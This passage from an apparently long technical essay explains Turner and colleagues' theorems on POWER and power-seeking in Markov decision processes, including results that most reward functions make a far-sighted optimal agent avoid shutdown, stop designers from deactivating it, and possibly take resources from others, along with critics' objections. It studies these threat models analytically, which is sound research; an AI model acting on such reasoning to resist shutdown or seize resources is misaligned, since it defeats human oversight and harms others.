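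Other properties of POWER fit the everyday idea of power. With IID rewards, POWER is lowest, here ½, exactly when the agent has no choices left. It is highest when the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there, which would give 8/9 in a world of eight states. If the agent can move between two states in one step either way, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ)/γ, so a reversible move hardly changes a patient agent's POWER.

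Start has a POWER of about 0.81 for a very patient agent, more than any state in the table. Every move from Start reduces the agent's POWER, since the agent can never come back. Turner and colleagues therefore define power-seeking by comparing actions. One action seeks POWER relative to another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Going right from Start is power-seeking compared with going to Off, even though it removes some of the agent's options.

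### Why not just count reachable states?

An older measure, *empowerment*, comes from information theory. Christoph Salge and colleagues define it as the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about the state it will observe n steps later. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Empowerment needs no assumption about rewards, which is an advantage over POWER.

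In the small world, the agent can settle at R2 but not at L2, and empowerment does not capture this difference. From L1 the agent can be at either L1 or L2 after any number of steps, and from R1 it can be at either R1 or R2. Empowerment is therefore one bit at both L1 and R1, whatever the value of n.

Turner and colleagues object in an appendix that the choice of n is arbitrary and that empowerment may never converge as n grows. Take a hub with exits to two rooms, each of which leads straight back to the hub. After an odd number of steps the agent can be in either room, and after an even number it can only be at the hub, so its empowerment alternates between one bit and zero as n grows. With uniform rewards, the hub's POWER approaches 7/12 as the discount rate approaches 1.

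Their other objection is that empowerment measures only one moment at a time. Suppose an agent passes through A or B and then ends up permanently in C or D. In one version of this world, A leads only to C and B only to D. In another, the agent can go from either to either. Two states are reachable at every step in both versions. But the agent that can choose freely at each stage gets the better of A and B followed by the better of C and D, while the other agent may have to give up one to get the other. At a γ of 0.5, POWER is 0.67 for the agent with free choice and 0.62 for the other. Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories might deal with these cases. They prefer POWER for MDPs because its definition already uses optimal value.

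### Distributions and their orbits

All the values so far depend on uniform rewards. If rewards in the right-hand room ran only from 0 to ½ while the rest stayed as before, the POWER of R1 would drop to ⅓, below Off. If the distribution always put a reward of 1 on Off and 0 everywhere else, Off would be the most powerful state. A tailored distribution can make any part of an MDP look attractive, which was the reason for assuming IID rewards in 2019. But few real goals treat every state alike, as the IID assumption does.

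The 2021 paper deals with this by considering each reward function as part of its *orbit*, the set of all functions that result from rearranging which states get which rewards. A function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the other seven has an orbit of eight members, one for each place the 1 could go. A function with eight different rewards has an orbit of 40,320. Distributions over reward functions also have orbits, and each member comes from applying one rearrangement to every function the distribution might produce. The orbit of the distribution that made the right-hand room poor includes one that makes the left-hand room poor instead. Under that distribution, R1 is back at ⅔ and L1 has less than ⅓.

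Turner and colleagues then say that R1 has at least as much POWER as L1 for *most* distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members give R1 strictly more POWER as give L1 strictly more. An IID distribution is unchanged by any rearrangement, so it is the only member of its orbit, and a result that holds for "most" distributions must hold for it.

### The swap argument

The proofs work by pairing up reward functions. In the small world, the two functions in a pair have the rewards of L0 and R0 swapped, as well as those of L1 and R1 and of L2 and R2, but give the same rewards to Start and Off.

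1. Take any reward function for which going left from Start is strictly better than going right.
2. Exchange the rewards of the two rooms.
3. Every route through the left room has a mirror image in the right room. By going right, the agent can now follow the mirror image of its old route and earn exactly what it would have earned on the left.
4. Every route on the left mirrors one that was available on the right before the exchange. Going left is therefore worth at most what going right used to be worth.
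5. Going right is now strictly better than going left.

If going left also beat Off before the exchange, going right beats Off by at least the same margin afterward, because the exchange didn't change the value of Off.

Doing the exchange twice restores the original function, so no two left-favouring functions share a partner. Each partner is also in the same orbit as the original. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many functions that favour right as functions that favour left.

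The earlier example, with a reward of 1 on L0 and ½ on R2, illustrates this. At a γ of 0.5, going left is better, with a value of 0.5 compared with 0.25 for going right. After the exchange, the reward of 1 is on R0 and the ½ is on L2, so going right is better, with a value of 0.5 compared with about 0.17 for going left.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because the agent can stay at R2 but not at L2. Suppose R2 has a reward of 1, L1 has a reward of 0.8, and γ is 0.9. Going right then earns a discounted return of 8.1, and going left earns 6.48. After the exchange, L2 has the 1 and R1 has the 0.8. Going right still earns more, 6.48 against about 4.26, because the agent can be at L2 only every second step. Pairs like this one, in which both reward functions favour going right, make it optimal for more reward functions than going left.

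### Two propositions

The general results replace the two rooms with any two sets of options where one *contains a copy of* the other. A set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if swapping some states in pairs turns every member of the smaller set into a member of the larger.

Proposition 6.6 compares two states, s and s′. If the visit distributions available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones from s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions over bounded rewards, at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. If s also has a non-dominated visit distribution that the copy leaves out, the reverse claim is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. With R1 as s and L1 as s′, the copy consists of staying at R1 and alternating between R1 and R2. It leaves out moving to R2 and staying there, so the second conclusion also holds.

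Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, that the agent could take in its present state. It requires that the visit distributions that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. Two conclusions are then available, each with a condition of its own:

- If the agent can't return to its present state after taking a′, then a leads on average to at least as much POWER as a′, for most distributions over bounded rewards.
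- If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions in its present state (or an action with identical effects), then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, for most distributions of any kind.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, the reverse claims are false if action a also opens up a non-dominated course of action that the copy leaves out. Going right from Start meets all these conditions when compared with going left. The agent never returns to Start, and each room has only one entrance.

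The swap argument depends on the condition about entrances. Suppose a third door led from Start directly to R1. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms would then also change the value of the third door. If a reward function made going left optimal, its swapped partner might make the third door optimal, and going right would be optimal under neither function.

The proposition has separate conclusions about POWER and optimality because the option with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal, as in the trade school example. The proposition does not cover that example. College leads directly to two careers, while trade school leads directly to one and, a step later, to two more, so swapping states cannot make either set of plans part of the other. The paper concedes that such exact symmetries are hard to satisfy, and its theorems about average reward relax them by ignoring what happens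 along the way.

### How much "most" promises

The definition is satisfied even when as many reward functions favor one state as favor the other. For example, eight reward functions give 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest. R1 has more POWER than L1 when the 1 is on R1 or R2, and less when it is on L1 or L2. In the other four cases, both states have zero POWER.

If two states get a reward of 1 instead, the orbit has 28 members. R1 has more POWER in 11 of them, L1 has more in 9, and the other 8 are ties, so it would be misleading to say that nearly all goals favour R1. In general the propositions guarantee only that at least half of each orbit gives the favoured option a value at least as high as its rival's. Turner and colleagues suspect that incentives are stronger in more complex environments. Their proof needs only one suitable exchange, and they ask whether a million would guarantee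 stronger incentives. Counting orbit members also gives each one equal weight, although they acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some goals than others.

An action can be optimal for more goals than another action without being optimal for a majority of goals. With uniformly distributed rewards and a very patient agent, going right from Start is optimal for about 47% of reward functions, going left for 29% and going to Off for 24%. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and each of the three actions is optimal for a third of reward functions.

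The comparisons can't be chained together either. By Proposition 6.6, L1 has at least as much POWER as Off for most distributions, and R1 has at least as much as L1 for most distributions. It doesn't follow that all three are in that order for most distributions, because different members of the orbit may make up the two majorities. In the orbit of 28, L1 does at least as well as Off in 22 cases, and R1 does at least as well as L1 in 19. Both are true in only 14 cases, or in only 2 if ties don't count.

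## 2021: why most rewards make a far-sighted agent avoid shutdown

Going right from Start tends to beat going left because the right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one. Neither room contains a copy of Off, because an agent that chooses Off arrives after one step and stays there, while an agent that enters a room has to spend a step at L0 or R0, where it can't stay. Swapping states can't turn one of these histories into the other, so we can't use Proposition 6.9 to compare either room with shutdown.

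The extra step can make a difference, as shown by the eight reward functions that give 0 to one state and 1 to the other seven, with γ strictly between 0 and 1. If the 0 is on Off, going left is better than shutting down. If it is on L0, shutting down is better, because the agent can't enter the left room without passing through L0. If it is on L1, shutting down is also better, because an agent in that room can't avoid L1 for two steps in a row. The two options tie in the other five cases, so shutting down is better in two cases and going left in one.

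In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses the same small world and infers from Turner and colleagues' theorem that, for most reward functions, going left is at least as likely to be optimal as shutdown at any discount rate. The orbit above is a counterexample. The inference holds for an agent that maximises average reward, because a single step at L0 has no effect on an endless average. Turner and colleagues' main results about shutdown concern this kind of agent.

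### Where the agent ends up

A *recurrent state distribution*, or RSD, records the share of time that an agent spends in each state in the long run under a given policy. Turner and colleagues derive it from the visit distribution f, whose weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying every weight by 1 − γ turns them into shares that add up to 1, and the RSD is what these shares become as γ approaches 1:

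RSD = limit of (1 − γ) × f

For an agent that goes right from Start, moves to R2 and stays there, the shares are as follows.

| State | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| R0 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| R2 | 0.81 | 0.9801 | 1 |

The average reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its long-run share of the agent's time. States that the agent visits only a few times have a share of zero, so they don't affect the average. Only RSDs matter to a far-sighted agent, because two policies with the same RSD earn the same average reward whatever the agent does early on.

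Six RSDs are available from Start.

| Long-run behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Stay at L1 | R(L1) |
| Alternate between L1 and L2 | ½R(L1) + ½R(L2) |
| Stay at R1 | R(R1) |
| Stay at R2 | R(R2) |
| Alternate between R1 and R2 | ½R(R1) + ½R(R2) |
| Stay at Off | R(Off) |

As before, alternating between R1 and R2 is dominated and alternating between L1 and L2 is not. That leaves five RSDs, each of which is the only best choice for some reward function. In the limit, a state's POWER depends only on the RSDs available from it, so the length of the corridor no longer affects POWER either.

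### Comparing sets of end points

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs, D and D′, that are both available from the agent's present state. It has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′.
- No state that appears in D or D′ also appears in a non-dominated RSD outside the two sets.

For most distributions over reward functions, D is then at least as likely as D′ to contain an RSD with the highest average reward. The reverse is false if D also contains a non-dominated RSD outside the copy.

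The proof is another swap argument. Suppose D′ contains the best RSD, and we swap rewards between the paired states while leaving the rewards of states in neither set unchanged. The copy of D′ inside D now earns what D′ earned before. RSDs outside both sets earn the same as before, because the rewards of their states didn't change. The best RSD is therefore now in D. As in the earlier proof, every reward function that favours D′ has its own partner that favours D.

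In the small world, let D be the set of RSDs available in the right-hand room and D′ the set available in the left-hand room. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns D′ into a subset of D. The only other RSD is staying at Off, which shares no state with either room, so both conditions hold. D also contains staying at R2, which is not in that subset.

The theorem would be false without the second condition. Suppose D consists only of staying at L1 and D′ only of staying at Off. Each is a copy of the other, but L1 also appears in the alternation between L1 and L2. Let Off have a reward of 0.8, L2 a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0. Staying at Off is best, because alternating in the left room averages 0.5. After L1 and Off exchange rewards, staying at Off is no longer optimal, but neither is staying at L1, which earns 0.8 while alternating earns 0.9.

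If D is the whole left room, the problem disappears, and the theorem shows that the left room is at least as likely as Off to contain the best RSD.

### From one end point to shutdown

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single 1-cycle. D′ contains only the RSD of staying in that state forever, and D contains every other available RSD. No RSDs remain outside the two sets, so the second condition holds automatically. The first holds if the agent can be certain of reaching another 1-cycle, because swapping the two states then turns D′ into part of D.

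So if an agent can reach at least two 1-cycles with certainty, then for most distributions, going somewhere else is at least as likely to be optimal as staying in any particular one of them. If it can also reach a third, the reverse claim is false. From Start, the agent can reach four: L1, R1, R2 and Off.

For example, eight reward functions give 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest. For four of them, those with the 1 on L1, L2, R1 or R2, some policy that avoids Off is strictly better than staying there. Staying at Off is the only best choice for one, the function with the 1 on Off. For the other three, with the 1 on Start, L0 or R0, every policy averages 0, so all policies tie.

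The corollary applies to every 1-cycle, not only shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot idling in the middle of a room, where it can stay indefinitely. For most reward functions, a robot that maximises average reward won't stay on that spot forever, but it might still cross it many times. Shutdown is different because an agent that enters Off can never reach another 1-cycle, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. Thorstad is sceptical of much of what people have concluded from the theorems, but he does not challenge this inference.

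The inference is less complete when actions have random outcomes. Suppose a fourth door leads to Off with probability ½ and otherwise to a treasure room that no other route reaches. If the treasure room has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0, the agent should take that door, since doing so gives an average reward of ½ and any other choice gives 0. The corollary counts the result as an RSD other than staying at Off, even though the policy shuts the agent down with probability ½. It therefore limits how often guaranteed shutdown is optimal, but it doesn't rule out risking shutdown for reward.

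### Pac-Man without the score

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man. They remove the usual score for eating pellets and keep only the dynamics, the rules for how the screen changes after each move. A reward function can then assign any number to any screen, so most of the resulting goals have nothing to do with eating pellets.

In the paper's example, a ghost is immediately to the player's left. Going left leads to death and a "game over" state that the player can never leave, while other directions keep thousands of RSDs within reach. Some reward functions give the "game over" state the highest reward, and an agent with one of those goals should go left. By Corollary 6.14, most do not, so a patient agent tends to avoid dying on the next move.

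How strongly the result favors survival depends on how the model represents death. In the 2021 paper, the game-over state shows the final position on the board, so deaths in different places lead to different terminal states. The result therefore shows only that the player tends not to die right away. It may stay alive so that it can die later in a game-over state with a higher reward.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's post accompanying the early version of the paper, instead supposes that every death leads to the same game-over screen. All deaths then count as one end point, compared with thousands of cycles that the player can reach only by avoiding the ghosts, so most goals favour avoiding death altogether. Thorstad exploits this sensitivity to the number of states with a thought experiment that replaces shutdown with many harmless states.

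### How many reward functions is "most"?

The corollary guarantees only that shutdown doesn't win a majority. With IID rewards from a continuous distribution, a simple count gives a much better figure. Ties have probability zero, and each state is as likely as any other to have the highest reward. Suppose the agent can settle in Off or in any of n other states, and no other cycle is worth following. Shutdown is then optimal with probability

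1 / (n + 1)

With 9 alternatives this is 10%, and with 999 it is 0.1%. A cycle that competes with the 1-cycles, like the alternation between L1 and L2, can only reduce it further.

Turner uses this kind of count to answer a sceptic who says that any claim about what agents generally avoid is subjective. In a well-known AI textbook example, an agent moves around a grid of eleven squares, one of which is a bad place to be. The sceptic points out that some reward functions make the bad square the best destination. Turner replies that if the agent can stay on any square, a particular square has only a 1 in 11 chance of carrying the highest reward. It is easy to see that a single end point is optimal for few goals, even though it is hard to work out what is optimal for most of them.

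The same counting argument applies to noughts and crosses if the opponent follows a fixed rule. In the position Turner analyses, five of the moves each end the game, while a sixth keeps five other final positions open. If rewards are drawn uniformly, a sufficiently patient agent should make the sixth move for half of all reward functions and each of the other moves for a tenth.

In the eight-state world, Off is one of four 1-cycles, so the formula gives an upper limit of 25%. The exact figure is lower because the agent can also alternate between states in the left room. A short calculation gives this figure when rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

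Let M be the best average reward in the left room. M is R(L1) if R(L1) is higher than R(L2), and the average of the two otherwise. Going left is optimal if Off, R1 and R2 all have rewards below M. For a given M this has probability M³, so the probability that going left is optimal is the average of M³.

1. The cases in which L1 has the higher reward contribute the integral of x³ × x from 0 to 1, which is 1/5. Here x is the reward of L1, and also the probability that L2 has a lower one.
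2. The cases in which L2 has the higher reward contribute half the average of ((R(L1) + R(L2))/2)³. The cube of the sum averages 3/2, so this is ½ × ⅛ × 3/2, or 3/32.
3. The left room therefore wins with probability 1/5 + 3/32 = 47/160.
4. The remaining 113/160 is split equally among Off, R1 and R2, since nothing distinguishes them under average reward. Each gets 113/480, or about 23.5%.

Working directly from the reward of Off gives the same answer. If that reward is x, the chance that neither R1 nor R2 exceeds it is x². The chance that nothing in the left room exceeds it is 3x²/2 when x is at most ½, and (4x − x² − 1)/2 when x is larger. Multiplying the two chances and integrating over x gives 9/960 for the lower half of the range and 217/960 for the upper half, for a total of 113/480.

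| Best long-run behaviour | Probability |
|---|---|
| Stay at R1 | 23.5% |
| Stay at R2 | 23.5% |
| Stay at Off | 23.5% |
| Stay at L1 | 20.0% |
| Alternate between L1 and L2 | 9.4% |

Off is at least as likely as any other single end point to be the best, and more likely than L1. The agent avoids shutdown for 76.5% of reward functions only because there are more alternatives.

A similar guarantee holds without uniform rewards. If Off is strictly best under some reward function, swapping its reward with that of R1, R2 or L1 makes that option strictly best instead. Each such function therefore yields three others under which Off is not best, and no two such functions yield the same one. Shutdown can therefore be strictly best for at most a quarter of the reward functions in any orbit.

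Turner's follow-up post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, generalises this argument. If one set of options contains n non-overlapping copies of another, the larger set contains an optimal option for at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in every orbit. Turner also conjectures a slightly stronger bound for cases where the numbers don't divide evenly. For example, if dying leaves 2 end points and living leaves 51, the larger set contains 25 full copies of the smaller one, so the proved result guarantees at least 25/26, while the conjecture would give 51/53.

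Turner infers that in a world with trillions of possible futures for a living agent, and few for a dead one, nearly every variant of every goal would favour survival. He adds that if the death states are strictly worse than the best alternative, the agent will try to avoid them in every situation. That is true only while the agent can still reach the better alternative. An agent that likes R2 best and Off second-best avoids Off at Start, but would go straight to Off if the right-hand door were locked. In 2023 Turner added a note to the post, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because real policies aren't optimal and reward functions aren't goals.

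### The route and the discount rate

Theorem 6.13 covers where the agent ends up but not how it gets there. In the trade school example, an agent that maximises average reward could start at trade school whatever its goal, because the detour does not lower that average.

Turner and colleagues consider a fork where two actions lead to separate sets of RSDs, one of which contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set tends to be optimal and to seek POWER. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Shutdown is the clearest case because one branch is a single state.

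The results also don't carry over automatically to an agent that is merely very patient. Suppose Off has a reward of 0.6, R2 has 0.65 and everything else has 0. R2 gives the higher average reward but takes one step longer to reach than Off, so the agent should go to R2 only if γ is above 0.6/0.65, or about 0.92. If R2's reward were 0.601, γ would have to be above 0.998. No single value of γ below 1 is high enough for every reward function.

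Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks POWER in the limit also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. They left the corresponding question about which actions are optimal to future work. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) study shutdown with discounting. They consider a state that the agent can keep revisiting, so that its discounted number of visits grows without limit as γ approaches 1. When γ is above some threshold, swapping that state's reward with the shutdown reward turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that doesn't.

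### The conjecture about resources

Turner and colleagues discuss a case in which designers plan to deactivate an agent if it misbehaves. An agent that maximised average reward would generally stop them if it physically could. This conclusion applies the corollary to a world in which complying leads to a terminal state and resisting leads to other states. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

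Thorstad complains that this suggestion comes "without extended argument", so he tries to supply one. He suggests that an agent that wants to keep its options open may have to take as much as it can, both to be able to do more and to prevent humans from closing options off. He replies by drawing on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might itself close options, for instance by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with.

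Depending on the environment, Theorem 6.13 could imply that most reward functions favour taking resources from others, or that most favour leaving them alone. Suppose an agent must choose irreversibly between seizing a neighbour's workshop and leaving it alone. If seizing it leads to five possible end points and leaving it alone leads to three different ones, most reward functions favour seizing it. But the neighbour might go on to build things that the agent couldn't build alone. If leaving the workshop alone therefore leads to eight end points instead of three, most reward functions favour leaving it alone. Proving the conjecture would require showing that taking resources from others usually opens up more end points than it closes.

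## 2021 to 2022: which environments the theorems cover

The theorems wouldn't automatically favour seizing the workshop, even if it did open up more end points. They rank one set of options above another only if the first contains an exact copy of the second, and some of them also require the two sets to be separate. In online discussions of the 2021 paper, one critic complained that readers had to work through about twenty definitions to learn which worlds meet these conditions. Turner agreed that the explanation could be clearer.

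The critic also thought that very few worlds meet the theorems' conditions. The critic held that the theorems generally fail if chance affects what happens or if the agent can take an action that it could later undo, and that they may fail in worlds that contain loops. This can't be true of every world, because both rooms of the eight-state world contain loops and the theorems apply there. These objections apply much more strongly to some of the theorems than to others.

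### An exact copy

Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it will alternate forever between two states, A and B. If it goes right, it can settle in C, D or E. Theorem 6.13 can't be used to compare the two sides, even though the right seems to offer more, because no relabelling of states turns the long-run pattern on the left into one on the right. On the left, the agent divides its time equally between two states, whereas on the right it ends up spending all of its time in one.

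Going right is still best for most goals. Going left is strictly better only if the average of A and B is higher than each of C, D and E. This requires the highest of the five rewards to be on A or B, which is true for at most two-fifths of the reward functions in any orbit. With uniformly distributed rewards, going left is best for 3/16 of reward functions, or about 19%.

If the agent could also walk back and forth between C and D, the theorem would apply, because that pattern is a copy of alternating between A and B. But alternating between C and D is dominated, so the agent doesn't need the new passage. The theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a world can fail to meet them and still have the tendency the theorems describe.

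### Overlapping end points

The prediction can also be reversed in some environments. The critic's example resembles a car on a one-way street. Suppose the street has five states in a row, and the agent can stay or move on in each of the first four. The fifth, which it can never leave, represents shutdown. The figures below assume uniform rewards and a very patient agent.

| Present state | POWER after staying | POWER after moving on | Share of goals for which moving on is best |
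|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Staying always seeks more POWER, but in the first three states most goals favour moving on. Turner replied that the example breaks the condition about separate end points, because an agent that stays at the first state can still reach everything further down the street. He added that the theory correctly predicts where the agent ends up. Starting from the first state, the agent keeps driving towards shutdown but avoids it for four-fifths of goals.

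The trade school example has the same defect, because a trade school graduate can still go to college. Turner and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in their Appendix B, where they explain that POWER depends on the mean of what an agent can achieve, while the probability that an action is optimal behaves more like a median. In the trade school case, the career that only trade school offers is the best of the three for a third of goals, and it beats the next best by ¼ on average. For the other two-thirds, college is better, but only because it avoids a short delay, which makes a negligible difference to a very patient agent. Averaged over all goals, trade school is better by ⅓ × ¼, or 1/12, which is the gap between ¾ and ⅔. Counting goals without weighing these margins favours college by two to one.

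The appendix also disproves the weaker claim that an action with more POWER for most distributions must be optimal more often for most distributions. A patient agent has at least as much POWER at trade school as at college under every distribution. But under the IID uniform reward distribution, which is the only member of its orbit, college is more likely to be optimal.

### Moves the agent can undo

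The theorems can apply in some states where the agent could take a reversible action, though the critic held that they never do. Suppose the agent in the eight-state world could also wait at Start. Proposition 6.9 would still rank going right above going left, because the agent can't come back from either room and can enter each one only by its own door. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms doesn't affect the value of waiting.

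The objection does succeed against comparisons that involve waiting. An agent that waits keeps every option open, so waiting seeks more POWER than entering a room. But for a patient agent, waiting forever is the best plan only if Start has a higher reward than anything else available.

The results about average reward are also limited when moves are reversible. If a robot in an open room can always retrace its steps, no first step rules out any destination, so all first steps are equally good for average reward. Theorem 6.13 can then be used to compare the robot's destinations but not its next moves.

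Proposition 5.5 puts a number on how little a reversible move matters. Suppose all rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can get from s to s′, and from s′ to s, in one step with certainty. Then

|POWER(s) − POWER(s′)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

For rewards between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is 1 − γ, slightly tighter than the bound of (1 − γ)/γ given earlier.

To prove this, suppose s has more POWER. An agent at s′ can always begin by stepping to s. In the weighted average that defines POWER, this first step has weight 1 − γ and earns at least b. From then on the agent can do whatever it could have done from s, with the remaining weight γ. So

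POWER(s′) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ × POWER(s)

So POWER(s′) is lower than POWER(s) by at most (1 − γ) × (POWER(s) − b), and no state can have a POWER above c.

L1 and L2, for example, differ in POWER by 0.056 when γ is 0.5, and the proposition allows a difference of up to 0.5. When γ is 0.99, they differ by 0.0008, and the proposition allows up to 0.01. The same argument covers states that are k steps apart in both directions, with 1 − γᵏ in place of 1 − γ. A far-sighted agent can therefore gain or lose much POWER only through moves that it can't undo or would need a very long time to undo.

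Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it is irreversible and would reduce the robot's options. The critic answered that swapping the labels "intact" and "broken" turns every goal that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken one. Turner then clarified that his claim was about breaking the vase immediately, not eventually.

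In the simplest model, the robot has to step around the vase or through it. If it steps around, it can leave the vase intact forever or break it later. Proposition 6.9 applies, but it allows ties, and this model produces one. Excluding reward functions that are indifferent, half give more reward for a broken vase, and a robot with one of those has no reason to delay breaking it. If an intact vase can also be put on a shelf permanently, then with uniform rewards, breaking the vase at once is best for only a third of a very patient robot's possible goals. The tendency to spare the vase therefore depends on whether the robot can do more with an intact vase than leave it or break it.

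### Chance

The definitions allow actions to have random outcomes, and some environments with random outcomes meet the theorems' conditions exactly. Suppose going left at a fork leads to a coin toss that puts the agent in A or B permanently. Going right lets the agent choose between two such tosses, one for C or D and the other for E or F. If all three coins are fair, swapping A with C and B with D turns the left-hand toss into one of the right-hand tosses. Theorem 6.13 then applies, and with IID rewards from a continuous distribution, going right is best for two-thirds of goals.

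If the coin on the left lands on A with probability 0.51, the copy is no longer exact and the theorem no longer applies. The critic made the same point with an action that kills the agent with probability 0.7515746. Unless that exact probability appears among the alternatives, no relabelling will match the two sets. He concluded that the theorems almost never apply in worlds with chance.

The paper does state, in its discussion of future work, that "irregular stochasticity" can make the similarity requirement of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy. Turner also replied that the theorems should almost hold in worlds that almost have the right symmetries. He only sketched an argument, based on the idea that small changes in the available options should cause small changes in how often each is optimal. He is right about the biased coin. With uniform rewards, the bias changes the two-thirds figure by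 less than a tenth of a percentage point. Going right is also still better under ten of the 15 reward functions that assign a reward of 1 to two of the six end states and 0 to the rest.

The critic's more damaging example, a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random, is far from almost symmetrical. The state of the game includes the ghost's position, so the player can't hold the game in any one state while alive. Corollary 6.14 needs a second 1-cycle that the agent can reach with certainty. If going left means immediate death, "game over" may be the only such state, and then the corollary doesn't establish whether the player should avoid it.

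The loss is also more than technical. For example, an agent might be able to shut down or choose one of ten regions to live in, where chance moves it around so that it spends equal time in each of the region's 100 states. Each region's average reward is then close to the average for the whole map, whatever the goal. Staying on keeps 1,000 states within reach, but they are worth little to the agent because it can't choose among them. With uniformly distributed rewards, shutdown is best for about 46% of goals, compared with 1 in 1,001 if the agent could settle in any one state. If nine-tenths of the states carry a reward of 1 and the others 0, shutdown is strictly best in about 90% of the orbit, because the shutdown state usually has a reward of 1 and almost every region contains some zeros.

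The dispute therefore has a different answer for each result. The table includes Proposition 6.12, which compares the POWER of two states by the long-run patterns available from each.

| Result | If the agent can undo moves | If outcomes are random |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6, POWER of two states | Applies | Probabilities must match exactly |
| Proposition 6.9, POWER of two actions | Applies unless the agent can return after the less favoured action | Probabilities must match exactly |
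| Proposition 6.9, which action is optimal | Fails if the agent can return and leave by a third exit | Probabilities must match exactly |
| Proposition 6.12, long-run POWER | Applies, but can only produce a tie between states that can reach each other | Long-run shares of time must match exactly |
| Theorem 6.13, sets of end points | Applies to destinations, not to the next move | Long-run shares of time must match exactly |
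| Corollary 6.14, a single 1-cycle | Applies to destinations, not to the next move | Needs two 1-cycles that the agent can reach with certainty |

The critic is mostly right about chance but mostly wrong about reversibility and loops. The shutdown results hold best in environments where the agent can reliably reach a state and stay there.

### Goals that depend on features

So far, the swaps have moved rewards freely from one state to another. Turner later called this unrealistic, because people reward a system for features they can observe, such as the dots that Pac-Man eats. In a world with a trillion states, nobody could assign each state its own number. He therefore extended the theorems to rewards that are weighted sums of features:

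R(s) = α₁ × feature₁(s) + α₂ × feature₂(s) + …

An orbit now consists of all the ways to rearrange the weights α₁, α₂ and so on among the features.

In one of his examples, an agent can go left, where it can end up on a triangle or a blank square, or right, where it can end up on a circle, a star or a blank square. If every square can have its own reward, the proved result guarantees only that going right is optimal for at least half of each orbit. Restricting the possible goals to rewards that depend only on the shape strengthens the tendency, raising the guarantee to two-thirds, because two of the three shapes are on the right.

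The extension requires features that respect the symmetry of the world. Swapping the states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping those. Turner gives an example that fails this test even though it looks symmetrical. The features are the agent's coordinates, x and y, and the agent starts at (0, 0). Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). The two branches mirror each other, but exchanging x and y doesn't turn one into the other. If both feature weights are negative, going left is better however we rearrange them, and if both are positive, going right is better. The theorems therefore predict no tendency in either direction.

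Some reward features remove the tendency to seek power even though a symmetry exists. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, it has one weight for each, and swapping the two weights turns any goal that favours life into one that favours death. Goals therefore split evenly between life and death, whereas with a separate reward for each state they might favour life by a thousand to one.

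The tendency also disappears if the goal can depend on a full record of the agent's actions. Suppose the agent first chooses whether to live or die, then presses one of two buttons. If it is alive, each button leads to a different observation, but if it is dead, the buttons do nothing. When the goal depends only on what the agent observes, there are two possible outcomes if it lives and one if it dies, so with IID rewards, living is best for two-thirds of goals. When the goal also depends on which button the agent pressed, there are two outcomes either way, so living is best for only half of goals. Turner concluded that the tendency is strong for goals about histories of observations, moderate for goals about states and absent for goals about histories of actions and observations together.

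The critic thought this counted against the whole approach. Anyone can add a log of the agent's actions to a world without changing what the agent can do, and a security camera in the robot's room nearly does this. It would be strange if installing a camera took away the robot's reason to avoid being switched off. Turner answered that the goals people would give the robot mostly ignore the log, so the tendency should survive among those goals, even though it disappears across the full set of goals that the enlarged world allows.

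Whether an agent needs power to achieve a goal can depend on details of the world as well as on the features. Turner considered the strategy game StarCraft II against an opponent with a fixed policy, where the reward is a weighted sum of the resources the player holds at the end. A positive weight on any resource gives the player a reason to gather it. If all the weights are negative, the player does best to spend everything, which takes little effort from the usual starting position. But another commenter pointed out that a player who began with a huge stockpile might first have to build infrastructure to spend it fast enough. Turner agreed that this could happen in other versions of the game.

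### Maps of POWER

POWER can still be calculated numerically in a world without useful symmetries. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, did this with Simon Suo for gridworlds, in which an agent on a grid of cells can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell at each step. They drew random reward functions, with each cell's reward independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They worked out the optimal policy for each function and averaged the results to get the POWER of every cell. Gladstone AI has released the code, called POWERplay, along with sample results.

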